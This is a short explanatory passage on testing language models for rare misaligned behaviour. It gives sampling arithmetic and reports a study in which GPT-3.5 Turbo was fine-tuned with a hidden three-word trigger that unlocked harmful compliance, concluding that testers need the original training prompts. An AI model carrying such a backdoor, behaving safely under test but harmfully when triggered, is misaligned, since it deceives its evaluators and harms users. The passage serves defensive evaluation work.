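Detecting rare behaviour requires many samples. If 0.4 percent of answers are misaligned, a sample of 200 independent answers will contain no misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time, and a sample of 800 will contain none about 4 percent of the time.

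Sampling more responses won't reveal a trigger that the test prompts don't contain. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they ended in three made-up words. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 4.2 percent of requests without the words and 63.3 percent with them. A tester could have found those words only in the training data, so developers should keep the original prompts from every data source and reuse them in the tests.
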